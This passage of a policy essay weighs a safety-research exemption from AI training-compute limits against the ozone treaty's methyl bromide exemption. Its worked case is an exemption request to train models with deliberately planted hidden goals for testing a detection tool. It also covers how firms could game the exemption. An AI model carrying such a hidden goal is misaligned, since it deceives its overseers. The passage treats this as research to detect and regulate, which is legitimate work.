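Each run therefore needs 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling. The whole request totals 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The panel first asks why the institute can't plant the goal in an existing model, which would take less than 10²³ operations. The institute has tried this, and its tool found the goal every time, but the researchers suspect that goals added late leave an obvious trace that goals learned from the start of training may not. The panel accepts this answer because the objection is specific and the institute has already run the smaller experiment.

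The panel then looks at the size of the training run. The request assumes 200 tokens per parameter, but in the institute's own trials with small models, the detection rate stopped changing at about 120. At that ratio, a model with 50 billion parameters needs 6 trillion tokens, and training it takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The panel also thinks a model with 15 billion parameters would be enough for the repeat. At the same ratio, training that model takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the ceiling and needs only ordinary approval.

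| | Requested (FLOP) | Exempted (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a hidden goal | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Clean model | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Repeat | 3 × 10²⁴ | none, now under the ceiling |
| Total | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

The institute gets 40 percent of what it asked for. A thousand H100 chips, running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, would finish the two exempt runs in about six weeks.

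The clean model carries the greater risk of abuse because it is a good general model trained past the ceiling, which a company that had lent the chips could use far more readily than a model with a planted goal. A firm looking for a way around the limit could propose a series of safety studies that each needed a new clean model for comparison. The archive therefore matters more than the permit here, because once it holds one clean model of that size, the panel can tell the next applicant to use it.

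### How long before exempt compute overtakes the rest?

Now suppose that a country limits total training compute and leaves safety research out of the count, as the ozone treaty does with quarantine. In the first year, counted compute is 95 units and exempt compute is 5. Counted compute then falls by 15 percent a year while exempt compute grows by 20 percent. The two are equal when

95 × 0.85ᵗ = 5 × 1.20ᵗ

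which gives t = ln(19) ÷ ln(1.20 ÷ 0.85), or about 8.5 years. If exempt compute stays at 5 units, it takes about 18 years.

For comparison, the last column shows a capped pool that starts at 5 units and shrinks by half a unit a year until it closes after ten years.

| Year | Counted | Exempt, growing 20% a year | Total of these two | Exempt, no growth | Exempt, capped pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
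| 0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 49.6 | 10.4 | 60.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 25.9 | 21.5 | 47.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 13.5 | 44.6 | 58.1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 16 | 7.1 | 92.4 | 99.5 | 5.0 | 0 |

In the growing case, total compute reaches its lowest point shortly after year 8, just before exempt compute overtakes the rest. After 16 years the total is almost back where it started, even though every developer has obeyed the limit. Exempt compute also becomes the larger part in the case without growth, but by then the total is only about 10 units and the limit has worked. The date of overtaking is therefore a poor warning sign on its own, as it was for methyl bromide. A regulator should mainly track the quantity of exempt compute and use its share of the total as context.

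Growth of 20 percent a year is also faster than any large user in the methyl bromide figures sustained over a long period. India's exempt consumption grew by roughly 10 percent a year between 2007 and 2024. At that rate, exempt compute would overtake counted compute after about 11 years. But the amount of cargo limits how much fumigation is needed, and safety research has no such natural limit. Developers can also move compute between categories overnight. If they relabel 5 units of ordinary training as safety work at the outset, exempt compute overtakes counted compute after about six and a half years, and they can use the 5 units freed under the limit for something else.

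The capped pool avoids these problems but has two of its own. In some years the panel would have to refuse good projects because earlier applicants had used up the pool. The schedule also assumes that the need for exempt runs will shrink, and nobody knows whether it will. If it doesn't, the parties could vote to enlarge the pool, and they would be debating a definite quantity with the results of earlier projects to consult. It would also be much easier to agree on a pool at the start, before companies had come to depend on exempt runs.

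### Where the analogy fails

Methyl bromide is gone once a fumigator has used it, but a trained model can be copied at almost no cost and used by any number of people for years. Ending a fumigation exemption stops the fumigation, whereas the models trained under an exemption still exist after it ends. If one of them leaks, the small amount of compute used to train it is no guide to the harm it can do. Counting FLOP can therefore help control how many dangerous models are created, but separate rules are needed on who may hold and run them. Because models can be reused, one exempt model can also serve hundreds of studies, while a tonne of stored methyl bromide could replace new production only once.

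The amount of work a unit of compute can do also changes, whereas a tonne of methyl bromide destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1992, even if the parties have revised their estimate of that amount. If efficiency triples every year, 5 units of compute would do the work of 15 after one year and 45 after two. In less than three years, a pool fixed at 5 units could do what the whole country's 100 units could when the limit began. Even the shrinking pool in the table would become more capable, because its 3 units in year 4 would do the work of about 243 original ones. To keep capability constant, the pool would have to shrink by two-thirds every year, and so would the limit on everyone else.

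Scher and colleagues answer this by restricting research into better training methods, which would slow the trend if it worked. They admit that progress can also come in jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Their treaty lets officials lower the thresholds quickly when that happens. The July version of FRONTIER lets an official raise its threshold but not lower it, so over time it would miss more and more models as capable as the ones it was written for.

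The most important difference is that exempt AI safety research might reduce the risk that the limits address. Fumigating strawberry fields never repaired the ozone layer, so every tonne of methyl bromide that the parties refused helped protect it. Refusing a safety run could increase the danger, because the run might have led to a safeguard that protects everyone, including from models that no limit covers. Ending an exemption early is therefore not obviously a success. Quarantine fumigation is a closer parallel than strawberry fumigation because it prevents a serious harm, though a different one from the harm that the treaty addresses.

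This is a real reason to be more generous with safety research than the parties were with growers. But every applicant will give it, including those who mainly want a bigger model, and a panel can't measure the benefit of a discovery that nobody has made yet. It can, however, examine what earlier exempt runs led to. If after five years they hadn't changed any safeguard or limit, or ruled out any danger, the claim that the next run will make the world safer would deserve much less weight.
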